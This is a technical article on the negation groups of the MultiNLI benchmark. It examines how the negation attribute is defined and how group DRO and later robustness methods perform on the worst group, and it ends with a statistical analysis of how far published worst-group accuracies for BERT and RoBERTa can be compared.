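A word search doesn't detect what the words do in the sentence, whichever list it uses. The following pairs are invented, and the last column gives each pair's mark under the four-word list.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will certainly win. | There is no doubt that she will win. | Entailment | Yes |
| Everyone in the village knew him. | There was nobody who didn't know him. | Entailment | Yes |
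| The mayor refused to resign. | The mayor told reporters "I will never resign" that morning. | Neutral | Yes |
| The bus was empty. | There was no one on the bus. | Entailment | Yes |
| The bus was empty. | None of the seats had a passenger. | Entailment | No |
| Nobody answered the phone. | Someone answered the phone. | Contradiction | No |

In the first pair, "no" negates "doubt", so the sentence affirms that she will win. In the second, two negations cancel out, and the sentence means that everybody knew him. The program marks a hypothesis the same way whether it contains one negation or three. In the third pair, the negation is in the mayor's quoted words. The hypothesis is a positive claim that the mayor said them, and the label depends on whether that happened.

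"No one" is not on the list, but the program finds the "no" in it and so gives the right answer for the fourth pair. It also marks "nobody came" as a negation, but not "none of them came" or "not a single person came", which mean the same thing. Whether it marks "no-one" depends on how it handles hyphens. An address such as "No. 10" would count as a negation if the program ignored capitals and full stops.

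The last pair is a contradiction because of a negation in the premise. The program doesn't check the premise, so it puts the pair in the same group as contradictions with no negation, such as "The cat is black" followed by "The cat is white".

Ravuru and Srivastava's rule also makes errors. It splits only at spaces, so it misses "nothing" when a full stop follows. It is case-sensitive, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence. Its list of 21 forms also leaves out "nobody". As a result, none of the forms would match the hypothesis "Nobody said no.", though it contains two of the four original words. Another of their patterns includes a command to strip punctuation, but applies it to the words on the list, which have none, instead of to the sentence.

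Bruno and Roth's LawngNLI dataset gives an idea of how often a negation word does not negate the main claim. Their algorithm turns entailed hypotheses into contradictions by adding or removing "pivotal negation", the negation on which the truth of the hypothesis depends. About 50 percent of the hypotheses contain pivotal negation, while 58 percent contain a word on their list of negation words. So at least one in seven of the hypotheses with a negation word has no pivotal negation. The share in MultiNLI may be quite different, because legal sentences are longer and have more subordinate clauses in which a "not" can occur.

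Whether these cases are errors depends on what the mark is for. Sagawa and colleagues asked whether a model reacts to the word "no" regardless of its meaning. "No doubt" is an ideal test of this because it contains the word without making the sentence a denial. Careful linguistic annotation would remove such sentences from the rare groups and weaken the test. The same sentences would be noise in a test of whether a model handles negation correctly, as would all the unmarked sentences with "not". The mark suits the original question fairly well, but the name "has negation" suggests a test of handling negation.

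### What a yes or no discards

The attribute does not record which of the four words occurred. Gururangan and colleagues' figures imply that about 5,200 training contradictions contain "no", 3,400 contain "never" and 960 contain "nothing". If the rare groups have a similar mix, accuracy on them mostly reflects performance on "no" and "never". A model that does well with "no" and badly with "never" could get the same score as one that has moderate trouble with both.

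Group DRO does not require a yes-or-no attribute. For the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues also tried a version with five attributes and 64 groups. An attribute with one value for each of the four words and one for none of them would give MultiNLI 15 groups, though hypotheses that contain two of the words would fit more than one group. But some of these groups would be small. The 1,521 training entailments that contain one of the words would average 380 per word, and those in the test set about 230, with far fewer for the rarest word. The score on the worst of 15 groups could then depend on a few dozen pairs.

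The mark also ignores scope, which is the part of the sentence that a negation word negates. Given the premise "A guide led us up the hill", the hypothesis "A guide never led us up the hill" is a contradiction, but "A guide who never smiled led us up the hill" is neutral because "never" applies only to the smiling. Both hypotheses get the same mark. The mark doesn't record the word's position either, although a model might react more strongly to a sentence that begins with "nobody" than to one that ends with "nothing". Finding the scope of a negation is itself a research problem, so recording it for 412,349 hypotheses would have meant relying on another imperfect program.

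The attribute ignores the premise, which may be its most important omission because the label describes a relation between two sentences. Some of Ravuru and Srivastava's other patterns consider both sentences. When the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no", 83 percent of the pairs are contradictions, and the odds ratio is 10.0. These figures are rough because the pattern covers only 1 percent of contradictions, at most about 17 pairs in a sample of 5,000. A broader pattern requires exactly one of the two sentences to contain "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", so it includes pairs in which only the premise is negated. It covers 6.4 percent of contradictions with a precision of 73 percent.

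A pair can also end up in a rare group in the opposite case, when both sentences contain the same negation. "No one answered the phone" entails "No one picked up the phone", and a model can classify this pair correctly because the sentences are nearly identical. "There was silence for a moment" also entails that no one spoke, but classifying that pair depends on the meaning of "silence". Both pairs count as entailment with negation. A group's accuracy therefore depends partly on how many of its hypotheses repeat a negation from the premise and how many introduce a new one, which neither the mark nor the group sizes show.

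## Training models for the worst group

The rare groups barely affect the average loss, so standard training can leave the loss on them high. Group DRO is meant to prevent this by minimizing the worst group's loss instead of the average.

### The objective

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on the training pairs in group g for a model with parameters θ, and let n_g be the number of those pairs out of n. Standard training looks for the parameters that minimize

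sum over g of (n_g / n) × L_g(θ),

while group DRO looks for the parameters that minimize

maximum over g of L_g(θ).

The maximum follows from a more general aim. Sagawa and colleagues wanted a model that would do well on any mixture of the groups it might meet at test time. If group g has a share q_g of the mixture, the loss on the mixture is the sum of q_g × L_g(θ). For a given model, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, because adding pairs from any other group cannot raise the average. Preparing for every mixture is therefore the same as preparing for the worst group, and the objective becomes

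minimum over θ of maximum over q of [ sum over g of q_g × L_g(θ) ].

Other versions of DRO train a model to perform well on every distribution within some distance of the training data. This can make the model overly pessimistic, since many of those distributions are implausible. Using groups narrows the range to changes that a researcher already suspects, but the objective then covers only changes in how often the six groups occur.

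Group DRO needs the negation attribute of every training pair, but the model does not take the attribute as an input, so it can label new pairs without it.

### Two updates by hand

The training algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights q and the parameters θ. One update has four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training pair from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q × loss on the pair), where η_q is a fixed step size.
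3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the pair, in proportion to the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × (gradient of the loss).

As a toy example, suppose every hypothesis contains "never" and the only labels are "contradiction" and "other", which are also the two groups. The model has a single parameter θ and predicts "contradiction" with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 2, so p starts at 88 percent, and each group's weight starts at 0.5. The step sizes are η_q = 0.5 and η_θ = 1.

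The first update draws a pair labelled "other". The model gave that label a probability of 12 percent, so the loss is −log 0.12, or 2.13. The group's weight grows to 0.5 × e^(0.5 × 2.13) = 1.45, and dividing by the new total of 1.95 gives 0.74. The gradient for this pair equals p, so θ falls by 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65.

The next update samples a contradiction example. The model now assigns that label a probability of p = 0.79, so the loss is only 0.23 and the group's weight barely grows. The gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.21, and θ rises by 0.28 × 0.21 = 0.06.

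| | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group drawn | – | Other | Contradiction |
| Loss on the pair | – | 2.13 | 0.23 |
| Weight of "other" | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Weight of "contradiction" | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| θ | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Probability of "contradiction" | 88% | 79% | 80% |

Suppose 76 percent of the pairs in the toy model were contradictions, the same share as among MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word. Standard training would settle at p = 76 percent, with a loss of 0.27 on contradictions, 1.43 on the other pairs and 0.55 on average. Group DRO would settle at p = 50 percent, where the word makes neither answer more likely and both groups have a loss of 0.69. The average loss is higher than under standard training, but the worst group's loss is less than half as large.

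The algorithm processes pairs in batches and takes less than 5 percent longer than standard training. An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Changing the group weights gradually is more stable and allows a proof that, for convex losses (those with a single valley), the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. BERT's loss is not convex, so this proof does not apply, and the evidence for using the algorithm on MultiNLI is experimental.

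### BERT's scores in 2019 and 2020

Sagawa and colleagues trained the smaller of the two standard BERT models on the split, in batches of 32 pairs. They ran each method for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and, in a separate run, for 3 epochs, the number BERT's developers suggest.

| Training | Average, training set | Average, test set | Worst group, training set | Worst group, test set |
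|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 epochs | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, 20 epochs | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Standard, 3 epochs | 91.5% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 epochs | 86.1% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 epochs, the choice of method makes almost no difference. After 3 epochs, group DRO is 11.7 points better than standard training on the worst group and 1.4 points worse on average. The lower average amounts to about 1,700 fewer correct answers over the whole test set. If the worst group under standard training was neutral with negation, which has roughly 1,200 test pairs, group DRO gained at least 140 correct answers there. Group DRO makes more errors overall, so it only makes sense for someone who cares about the rare groups for their own sake or expects them to become more common.

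### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to gain

Losses are never negative, so a group's loss cannot exceed the average loss by more than a fixed factor:

L_g(θ) ≤ (n / n_g) × average loss.

For the smallest group, entailment with negation, the factor is 206,175 / 1,521, or about 136. If a model's average loss is 0.0001, its loss on that group is at most 0.014. A model that fits every training pair almost perfectly therefore nearly minimizes both objectives, and group DRO has no badly fitted group to improve. The algorithm then changes very little, because a loss near zero multiplies a group's weight by almost exactly 1 and the gradient is close to zero.

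The remaining problem is poor generalization. After 20 epochs of standard training, BERT's accuracy on its worst group was 99.9 percent in training and 65.7 percent in testing, a gap of 34 points, compared with 17 points for average accuracy. The training loss does not reflect this gap, so reweighting that loss cannot correct it directly.

Two models that fit the training data perfectly are equally good by either objective, but they may still be different models. Many parameter settings can fit the same data, and the course of training can affect which one a model reaches. On the bird photographs, group DRO scored 76.9 percent on the worst group after a perfect fit, compared with 60.0 percent for standard training. On the celebrity photographs both methods scored 41.1 percent, and on MultiNLI they differed by less than a point.

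Stopping training early leaves the model with some errors on its training data. With standard training, these errors fall disproportionately in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that, with enough regularization (anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely), good test accuracy on the worst group depends on good training accuracy on that group.

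Their MultiNLI figures fit this only partly. Among the models trained for 3 epochs, group DRO's advantage on the worst group was 4.7 points in training and 11.7 in testing. The other 7 points came from a smaller drop in accuracy between training and testing, 5.6 points instead of 12.6. This comparison is rough because the worst group in training may not be the worst in testing. But it suggests that group DRO led BERT to learn features that carry over better to new pairs, as well as to fit the training data better.

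Another form of regularization, the ℓ2 penalty, adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. It worked well on the photographs, where group DRO with a strong penalty reached 84.6 percent accuracy on the worst group of birds and 86.7 percent on the worst group of faces. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty. The 77.7 percent therefore depends on stopping BERT's training at the right time.

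### Drawing the groups equally often

A simpler remedy is to draw training pairs from all six groups equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tested this against the other methods, choosing each model's best epoch by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4 percent with standard training, 77.7 percent with group DRO and 64.8 percent with equal sampling. Equal sampling also had average accuracy 1.6 points lower than standard training. On the photographs, equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO.

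The group sizes may explain why it failed here. In an epoch with as many draws as there are training pairs, each group gets about 34,400 draws. A typical entailment with negation is then drawn 23 times per epoch, while one without negation is drawn once every two epochs. BERT can memorize a pair it sees that often without learning anything that would help with a new one. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar diagnosis, writing that the rare group received too much emphasis at the expense of the others.

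The group DRO algorithm, as described, also draws the groups equally often, but its group weights change with the losses. Once BERT fits a rare group, the losses there are small, so the other groups' weights grow in comparison and the repeated pairs have less effect on the parameters. This probably explains much of the 12.9-point difference between the two methods.

One might hope to find better fixed weights, but for a model like BERT there may be none. Suppose that a model has three possible settings and two groups:

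| Setting | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Group DRO chooses B, whose worst loss is 0.6. With fixed weights w and 1 − w, the weighted losses are 1 − w for A, 0.6 for B and w for C. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so A or C always has a lower weighted loss than B. Sagawa and colleagues use a continuous version of this example. They also prove that suitable weights always exist when the loss is convex. Finding them would still require solving the group DRO problem first.

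Group DRO may also work when the attribute is badly chosen. This matters for MultiNLI, where a list of four words defines the negation attribute. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the original groups, fell from 86.7 to 78.9 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for standard training. However, wearing lipstick is closely correlated with gender in these photographs, and they did not run a similar test with negation.

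### Methods that need fewer group labels

Computing the negation attribute takes seconds, but in many other applications people would have to label each example by hand. Later methods are therefore designed to need less information about the groups.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | What it does | Worst-group accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | Shifts weight to groups with high losses | 77.7% |
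| Subsampling | Training and validation sets | Discards pairs until all groups are equally large | 68.9% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Validation set | Repeats training with extra weight on the first model's errors | 72.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Validation set | Retrains the last layer on balanced groups | 74.7% |

Subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, needs as many labels as group DRO but is much simpler. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*. On the negation split, subsampling leaves 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 training pairs, 4 percent of the original. This removes the correlation between negation and contradiction, but leaves the model far less data for learning the rest of the task. Subsampling beats the 64.8 percent of equal sampling, perhaps because it doesn't repeatedly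 show the model the same rare pairs.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a model in the standard way for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a new model, counting those examples several times. They expect the first model to get many examples from rare groups wrong, so its errors can replace group labels in training. They use group labels only in the validation data, to choose settings such as how long to train the first model.

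Sagawa and colleagues' figures suggest that few training errors on MultiNLI come from the rare groups. After 3 epochs of standard training, BERT misclassified 8.5 percent of all training pairs, or about 17,500, and no more than 21.4 percent of any group. The two rare groups have 3,513 pairs, so they contributed at most 750 of the errors, or 4 percent. That is up to two and a half times their share of the training set, but if JTT upweighted these errors, the other 96 percent of the extra weight would go to pairs from the larger groups. JTT trains its first model for a different length of time, so its mix of errors may differ, but on MultiNLI it still seems mostly to emphasize hard pairs.

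Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a model with standard training has already learned useful features but combines them badly. Their method, DFR, keeps all of the network except its last layer, which turns the network's representation of a pair into a score for each label, and fits a new last layer to a sample of validation data with equally large groups. In the version of BERT used here, the last layer has about 2,300 of some 110 million parameters. The smallest group has around 600 validation pairs, so a balanced sample would contain about 3,600. DFR scores only 3 points below group DRO, which suggests that BERT represents much of the information needed for the rare groups even after standard training.

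### Whitening, which needs no group labels

Holstege and colleagues also refit the last layer, but without any information about groups. They start from the observation that a linear classifier prefers directions in which the representation varies a lot. Suppose that the representation has variance λ_k in direction k, and that v_k is the influence of one standard deviation in that direction on the classifier's score. An ℓ2 penalty on the classifier then amounts to

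sum over k of v_k² / λ_k.

Under an L2 penalty, a classifier is penalised only a twenty-fifth as much for using a direction with variance 25 as for using one with variance 1 to the same effect. If a spurious cue lies in a direction with high variance, the classifier will tend to favour it over better evidence. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated.

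On the bird photographs, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. On MultiNLI, whitening did not significantly change worst-group accuracy with an ordinary last layer, DFR or automatic feature reweighting, a related method that weights examples according to the original model's predictions. Whitening lowered it by 0.8 points when combined with NeuronTune, which removes the parts of the representation that are most active when the model makes mistakes.

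Holstege and colleagues found that, after whitening, the new MultiNLI classifier used directions with much lower variance but still scored about the same on the worst group. They suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense. The background of a photograph fills most of the image and can easily dominate its representation, whereas a negation word is one token in a sentence, and only 7 percent of the hypotheses contain one.

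### Penalizing the negation direction

A newer method uses the attribute to find the direction associated with negation and penalizes the classifier for following it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, call the method SCER. During training, it computes the average embedding of each group, meaning the average of the vectors that BERT produces for its pairs. It then compares groups in two ways:

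- Groups with the same label but different attribute values, such as entailment with and without negation. The average of these differences is the spurious direction, Δ_spur.
- Groups with the same attribute value but different labels, such as entailment and contradiction with negation. The average of these differences is the core direction, Δ_core.

The last layer has a weight vector β_j for each label j. After cancelling, the measure of how strongly it follows a direction Δ is

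average over j of (β_j · Δ) / (standard deviation of β_j · x),

where x is a pair's embedding. In words, it measures how far the scores move along that direction, compared with how much they vary in general. If S is this quantity for the spurious direction and C for the core direction, SCER minimizes

group DRO loss + λ_spur × S − λ_core × C,

where the two λ are settings that control the strength of each term.

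Park and colleagues motivate the formula with a theorem for two labels and two attribute values, in which the error on the worst group rises with S and falls with C. The theorem assumes that embeddings follow bell curves of the same shape in every group and that the rare groups are almost absent from training. The formula also averages signed numbers, so with three labels, a negation word that raises the score for contradiction and lowers the score for entailment could contribute little to S, even though this is the behaviour the penalty is meant to discourage.

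| BERT on MultiNLI | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Resampling | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| LISA, which blends training examples | 80.3% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| SCER | 80.4% | 76.8% |

SCER has the highest worst-group score in the table, but it leads group DRO by only 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Since SCER includes the group DRO loss, that loss could account for nearly all of its 10-point improvement over standard training. SCER's added terms help much more when the correlation is extreme. Park and colleagues also tested coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99 percent of the time, where SCER scored 56.0 percent and group DRO 38.7. The negation split has a much weaker correlation and over 1,500 training pairs even in its smallest group, so group DRO already has many counterexamples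 to learn from.

### The 2026 comparison

Ravuru and Srivastava trained both BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and compared several ways of removing spurious correlations. Their worst-group scores on the negation split include these:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 37.9% | – |
| SCER | 73.9% | 77.0% |

Ravuru and Srivastava found that SCER gained 11.8 points over standard training for BERT, close to the 10 points that Park and colleagues found, so a second team has now reproduced the benefit. However, they do not list group DRO among the methods they compare, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the embedding terms add to group DRO.

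Last-layer retraining fell far below DFR's original 74.7 percent, possibly because the two experiments balanced different groups. Ravuru and Srivastava wanted to avoid human group labels, so they built groups from surface patterns that their pipeline found. It found nine patterns for BERT, including word overlap between the sentences and the length of the hypothesis. They balanced the labels for each pattern separately, then pooled the results. Pairs chosen to balance word overlap can still have the usual link between negation and contradiction, so the pooled sample may not be balanced across the six groups. SCER, by contrast, received the original negation attribute, on which the score also depends.

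Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the poor result to the limits of the last layer, which they think cannot correct for patterns spread across three labels. That may be part of the reason, since the retrained BERT also lost 3.4 points on the ordinary MultiNLI development set. But DFR did well on the same task with groups based on negation, so the choice of groups must matter too. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the groups reflected mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, last-layer retraining was their best method for both models and beat SCER by about 5 points.

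RoBERTa reached 71.3 percent with standard training, which doesn't use the groups. It has nearly the same architecture as BERT but learned from much more text before training on MultiNLI. In this comparison, that difference raised accuracy on the worst group by 9.2 points, equal to most of the gain from applying SCER to BERT. SCER then added 5.7 points to RoBERTa, about half as much as it added to BERT. Better pretraining and training for the worst group therefore seem to fix some of the same errors.

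None of these scores is for a current large language model. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which surface features each one exploits, so they could check their results against those findings. They also used two larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, to propose patterns, edit sentence pairs and check the edits. Researchers could score such a model on the six groups without training it, since the released file gives the label and negation attribute of every test pair.

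## How far published scores can be compared

Published worst-group scores for BERT with standard training can differ by almost six points. Ravuru and Srivastava report 62.1 percent, while Liu and colleagues report 67.9 percent in their study of JTT. Some gains claimed for newer methods are smaller than that difference. To judge a gain, a reader needs to know how many test pairs it is based on, which group had the lowest accuracy, what data the model had already been trained on and how the researchers chose its settings.

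### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n pairs from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

About 95 percent of the time, the measured accuracy lies within two standard errors of the true one.

Holstege and colleagues count 613 entailment pairs and 797 neutral pairs with a negation word in the validation set. If the proportions are the same in the test set, it has about 915 and 1,195 such pairs. If a model gets 66.4 percent of a group right, the standard error is 1.6 points for the entailment pairs and 1.4 for the neutral pairs. A score of 66.4 percent is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 63 to 70 percent.

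Sagawa and colleagues report such errors for their main comparison: 1.6 points for standard training, 1.6 for equal sampling and 1.4 for group DRO. If the errors are independent, the error of a difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. Group DRO scored 11.3 points above standard training, with an error of √(1.6² + 1.4²) = 2.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Equal sampling clearly did worse than group DRO, but it scored only 1.6 points below standard training, with an error of 2.3, so that difference could be due to chance.

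The calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models answer the same pairs and tend to get the same hard ones wrong. A more sensitive test counts only the pairs that exactly one model gets right. That requires the models' individual answers, which a table of accuracies does not include.

### Five pairs out of 87

Ravuru and Srivastava evaluated their models on MultiNLI's official development sets, which are much smaller than the reshuffled test set. The matched set has 9,815 pairs. At the usual rates, about 95 of them would be neutral pairs with a negation word, and about 73 would be entailment pairs with one.

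Their scores allow a better estimate. An accuracy is a whole number of right answers divided by the size of the group, so only some group sizes can produce a given percentage. Four of their worst-group scores fit a group of 87 pairs:

| Model and training | Worst-group accuracy | Right answers out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 62.1% | 54 |
| BERT, last-layer retraining | 37.9% | 33 |
| RoBERTa, standard | 71.3% | 62 |
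| RoBERTa, SCER | 77.0% | 67 |

No other size from 75 to 115 fits all four. The group is probably neutral with negation, since that is the closer of the two estimates. With 87 pairs, the standard error of BERT's 62.1 percent is 5.2 points, so the score is compatible with the 66.4 percent that Sagawa and colleagues found and is not evidence that BERT did worse in 2026.

SCER's gain of 5.7 points for RoBERTa amounts to five pairs. Even if SCER corrected five wrong answers and spoiled none, five fair coin flips would all land the same way one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that SCER helps RoBERTa at all. Last-layer retraining reduces the number of correct answers by 21, far more than chance would produce.

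BERT with SCER scores 73.9 percent, which no whole number of correct answers out of 87 pairs would give. Getting 51 out of 69 right would give that score, and 69 is close to the expected number of entailments with negation. SCER may have improved accuracy on the neutral group so much that the entailments became the worst group. In that case, the gain of 11.8 points is the difference between scores on two different sets of sentence pairs.

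### Why the minimum lies low

Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75 percent on each of two groups, and each measurement independently comes out at 73 or 77 percent with equal chance. The lower of the two is 77 only if both come out high, which happens a quarter of the time. The minimum therefore averages 74 percent, one point below the true accuracy.

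More generally, if two groups have the same true accuracy and their measurements have normally distributed errors with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the minimum falls short by an average of

√(s₁² + s₂²) / √(2π).

If a model's true accuracy is 75 percent on each of two rare groups, the lower of its two measured accuracies will on average fall below 75 percent by about 0.8 points in the reshuffled test set and 2.7 points in the official matched set. The same model would therefore tend to score about two points lower on the official set, because its groups are smaller.

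Measured worst-group accuracy falls furthest below the true value, on average, when the groups have similar accuracies. When one group is much less accurate than the rest, noise rarely changes which group is lowest, so the measured minimum is nearly unbiased. Group DRO brings the groups' accuracies closer together, so its measured worst-group accuracy slightly understates the true value.

### The smallest group and the worst group

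Models with standard training usually do worst on neutral with negation, not on the smallest group, entailment with negation. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, BERT was about 65 percent accurate on the worst group and 77 percent on the next. When the model answered only the half of the test pairs it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 75 percent on the worst group and 95 percent on the next, so many of the errors in the worst group were made with high confidence.

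The errors published by Sagawa and colleagues fit a different group. Solving the formula for n gives 840 to 930 pairs for all three methods, which is consistent with the entailments (about 915) but not the neutral pairs (about 1,195). Either the entailments were the worst group in those runs, or the researchers used the size of the smallest group to calculate the error. The published score does not identify the worst group, so two models with the same worst-group accuracy may do worst on different labels.

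The distinction also matters for methods that use group size. Sagawa and colleagues describe a version of group DRO that minimizes

maximum over g of [ L_g(θ) + C / √n_g ],

where C is a setting. The added term gives priority to small groups, which a model is more likely to overfit. *Selective Classification* used this version on MultiNLI with C = 1. The term is then 0.026 for entailment with negation, 0.022 for neutral with negation and 0.004 for the largest group. It favours both rare groups, but slightly favours the one that is usually not the worst.

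### What the reshuffle changed

Because about 95 percent of the pooled pairs come from the official training set, so do about 117,800 of the 123,712 test pairs.

Scoring a downloaded model that was already tuned on MultiNLI mostly tests it on pairs it has seen. The same is true of a large language model whose training data included MultiNLI, but not of a model trained only on the split's new training part. After three epochs of standard training, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points higher on its training pairs than on test pairs, so prior exposure could raise worst-group accuracy by about as much as group DRO does.

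About half of the official development pairs are also in the new training part, so a model trained on it cannot be fairly scored on the official development sets. The new test set does not measure transfer to unfamiliar genres, because the pool includes pairs from the mismatched set and the shuffle put about half of them into training. The official training set also contains about 6,700 pairs from the rare groups, compared with 3,513 in the new training part.

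Some of the test labels are wrong. *Selective Classification* examines two groups in which a model trained with group DRO became less accurate on its most confident answers, and judges 17 of the 20 pairs with the highest confidence to be mislabelled. These pairs are not typical, because a good model will be confidently "wrong" on mislabelled pairs. But such errors limit the score that a model can reach.

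Pairs that share a premise could cause a subtler leak. A model trained on a premise with its entailment and its contradiction could in principle label the remaining hypothesis neutral by elimination. For a quarter of test pairs, shuffling individual pairs would put both of the other pairs with the same premise in the training set.

The label counts suggest that the script did not simply shuffle the pairs individually. Individual shuffling would typically make the label proportions differ by about 0.2 percentage points between training and validation, while keeping the three pairs for each premise together would make them almost identical in every part. The largest difference in the released file is 0.014 points, and individual shuffling would produce such close agreement less than once in 300 attempts. The script therefore probably kept premises together or balanced the labels on purpose.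 Checking whether any premise appears in more than one part of the file would settle the question.

### Choosing settings with group labels

Researchers train models with several learning rates, numbers of epochs and often penalty strengths, then keep the model that does best on validation data. Sagawa and colleagues kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the group of every validation pair.

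The metric used to select an epoch can change the reported worst-group accuracy, even when the training method ignores groups. Suppose one epoch gives 83 percent average and 66 percent worst-group accuracy, and another epoch of the same run gives 82 and 72 percent. Selecting by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy raises the worst-group score from 66 to 72 percent.

Holstege and colleagues combined whitening with several methods, including automatic feature reweighting, which calculates its training weights without group labels. But they used group labels to choose its settings, comparing 96 combinations (4 values of one setting and 24 of another) by worst-group accuracy on half of the validation set. The choice is noisy because, among pairs with negation, that half has only about 400 neutral pairs and 300 entailments. For NeuronTune and for whitening with an ordinary last layer,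 they chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the three classes, which needs no group labels.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models, covering 20 algorithms and 12 datasets. They compared several model-selection rules against an ideal rule that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. On six of the datasets, selecting by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal on average. Selecting by accuracy on the worst label, which also requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

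MultiNLI is not among those six, and the second rule is likely to work less well there. Only 2.9 percent of neutral pairs contain negation, so if a model's accuracy on them rose by 10 points, its accuracy on the neutral label would rise by only 0.3 points. With this rule, that rise would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between runs.

### The 2023 audit

The same study questions whether MultiNLI belongs with the other spurious-correlation datasets at all. Yang and colleagues treat an input x as a set of core features, which support the correct label, plus attributes such as a negation word. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label y is then

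P(y | x) = [ P(core | y) / P(core) ] × [ P(a | y, core) / P(a | core) ] × P(y).

The middle factor shows how an attribute a can distort the prediction. They distinguish two ways for this to happen:

- Spurious correlation: in training, the attribute is much more common with one label than it is overall, so P(a | y, core) ≫ P(a | core).
- Attribute imbalance: in training, one attribute value is much more common than another with the same label, so P(a | y, core) ≫ P(a′ | y, core).

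In both cases, the difference must disappear at test time. Leaving aside the core features, MultiNLI's training counts fit the second pattern better. Negation words appear in 16.3 percent of contradictions and 7.1 percent of all hypotheses, a ratio of 2.3. Among entailments, hypotheses without a negation word outnumber those with one by 44 to 1.

To measure the first pattern, Yang and colleagues use normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the attribute carries no information about the label and 1 if the two are perfectly correlated. For the second, they use normalized entropy, which is 1 if all attribute values are equally common and lower if one dominates. Applying their formulas to the group sizes in Holstege and colleagues gives these values:

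| Training set | Mutual information of attribute and label | Entropy of attribute | Classification by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.83 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | Attribute imbalance |

Class imbalance means that some labels are much rarer than others, which is not the case in MultiNLI.

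The classification reasonably describes the dataset as a whole. But mutual information is an average over all pairs, and 93 percent of the hypotheses have no negation word. A cue that is usually right but rare will have low mutual information, even if a model follows it whenever it appears. MultiNLI's value is also not very far below that of the celebrity photographs, which are classified as having a spurious correlation.

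In their main results, Yang and colleagues withheld the attribute during both training and validation. Methods that normally work with groups then had to work with the three labels. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best by worst-label accuracy and reran it with three random seeds. Several methods scored far lower on MultiNLI than they had in studies that used group labels:

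| Method | With group labels in training or validation | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| DFR | 74.7% | 63.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| JTT | 72.6% | 65.1% |

The left column combines several studies, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. Still, standard training has the same score in both columns, while the other methods lose between 6 and 14 points. Most of their advantage on this benchmark seems to come from group information. MultiNLI's labels are almost equally common, so balancing them does not address their correlation with negation. No method in the main results beat standard training by more than 0.4 points, and one that concentrates on the examples with the highest losses fell to 48.2 percent.

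Yang and colleagues conclude that current algorithms help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but help little with attribute imbalance. For MultiNLI, this holds only when the groups are unknown. With group labels, the same kinds of methods gain 6 to 11 points.

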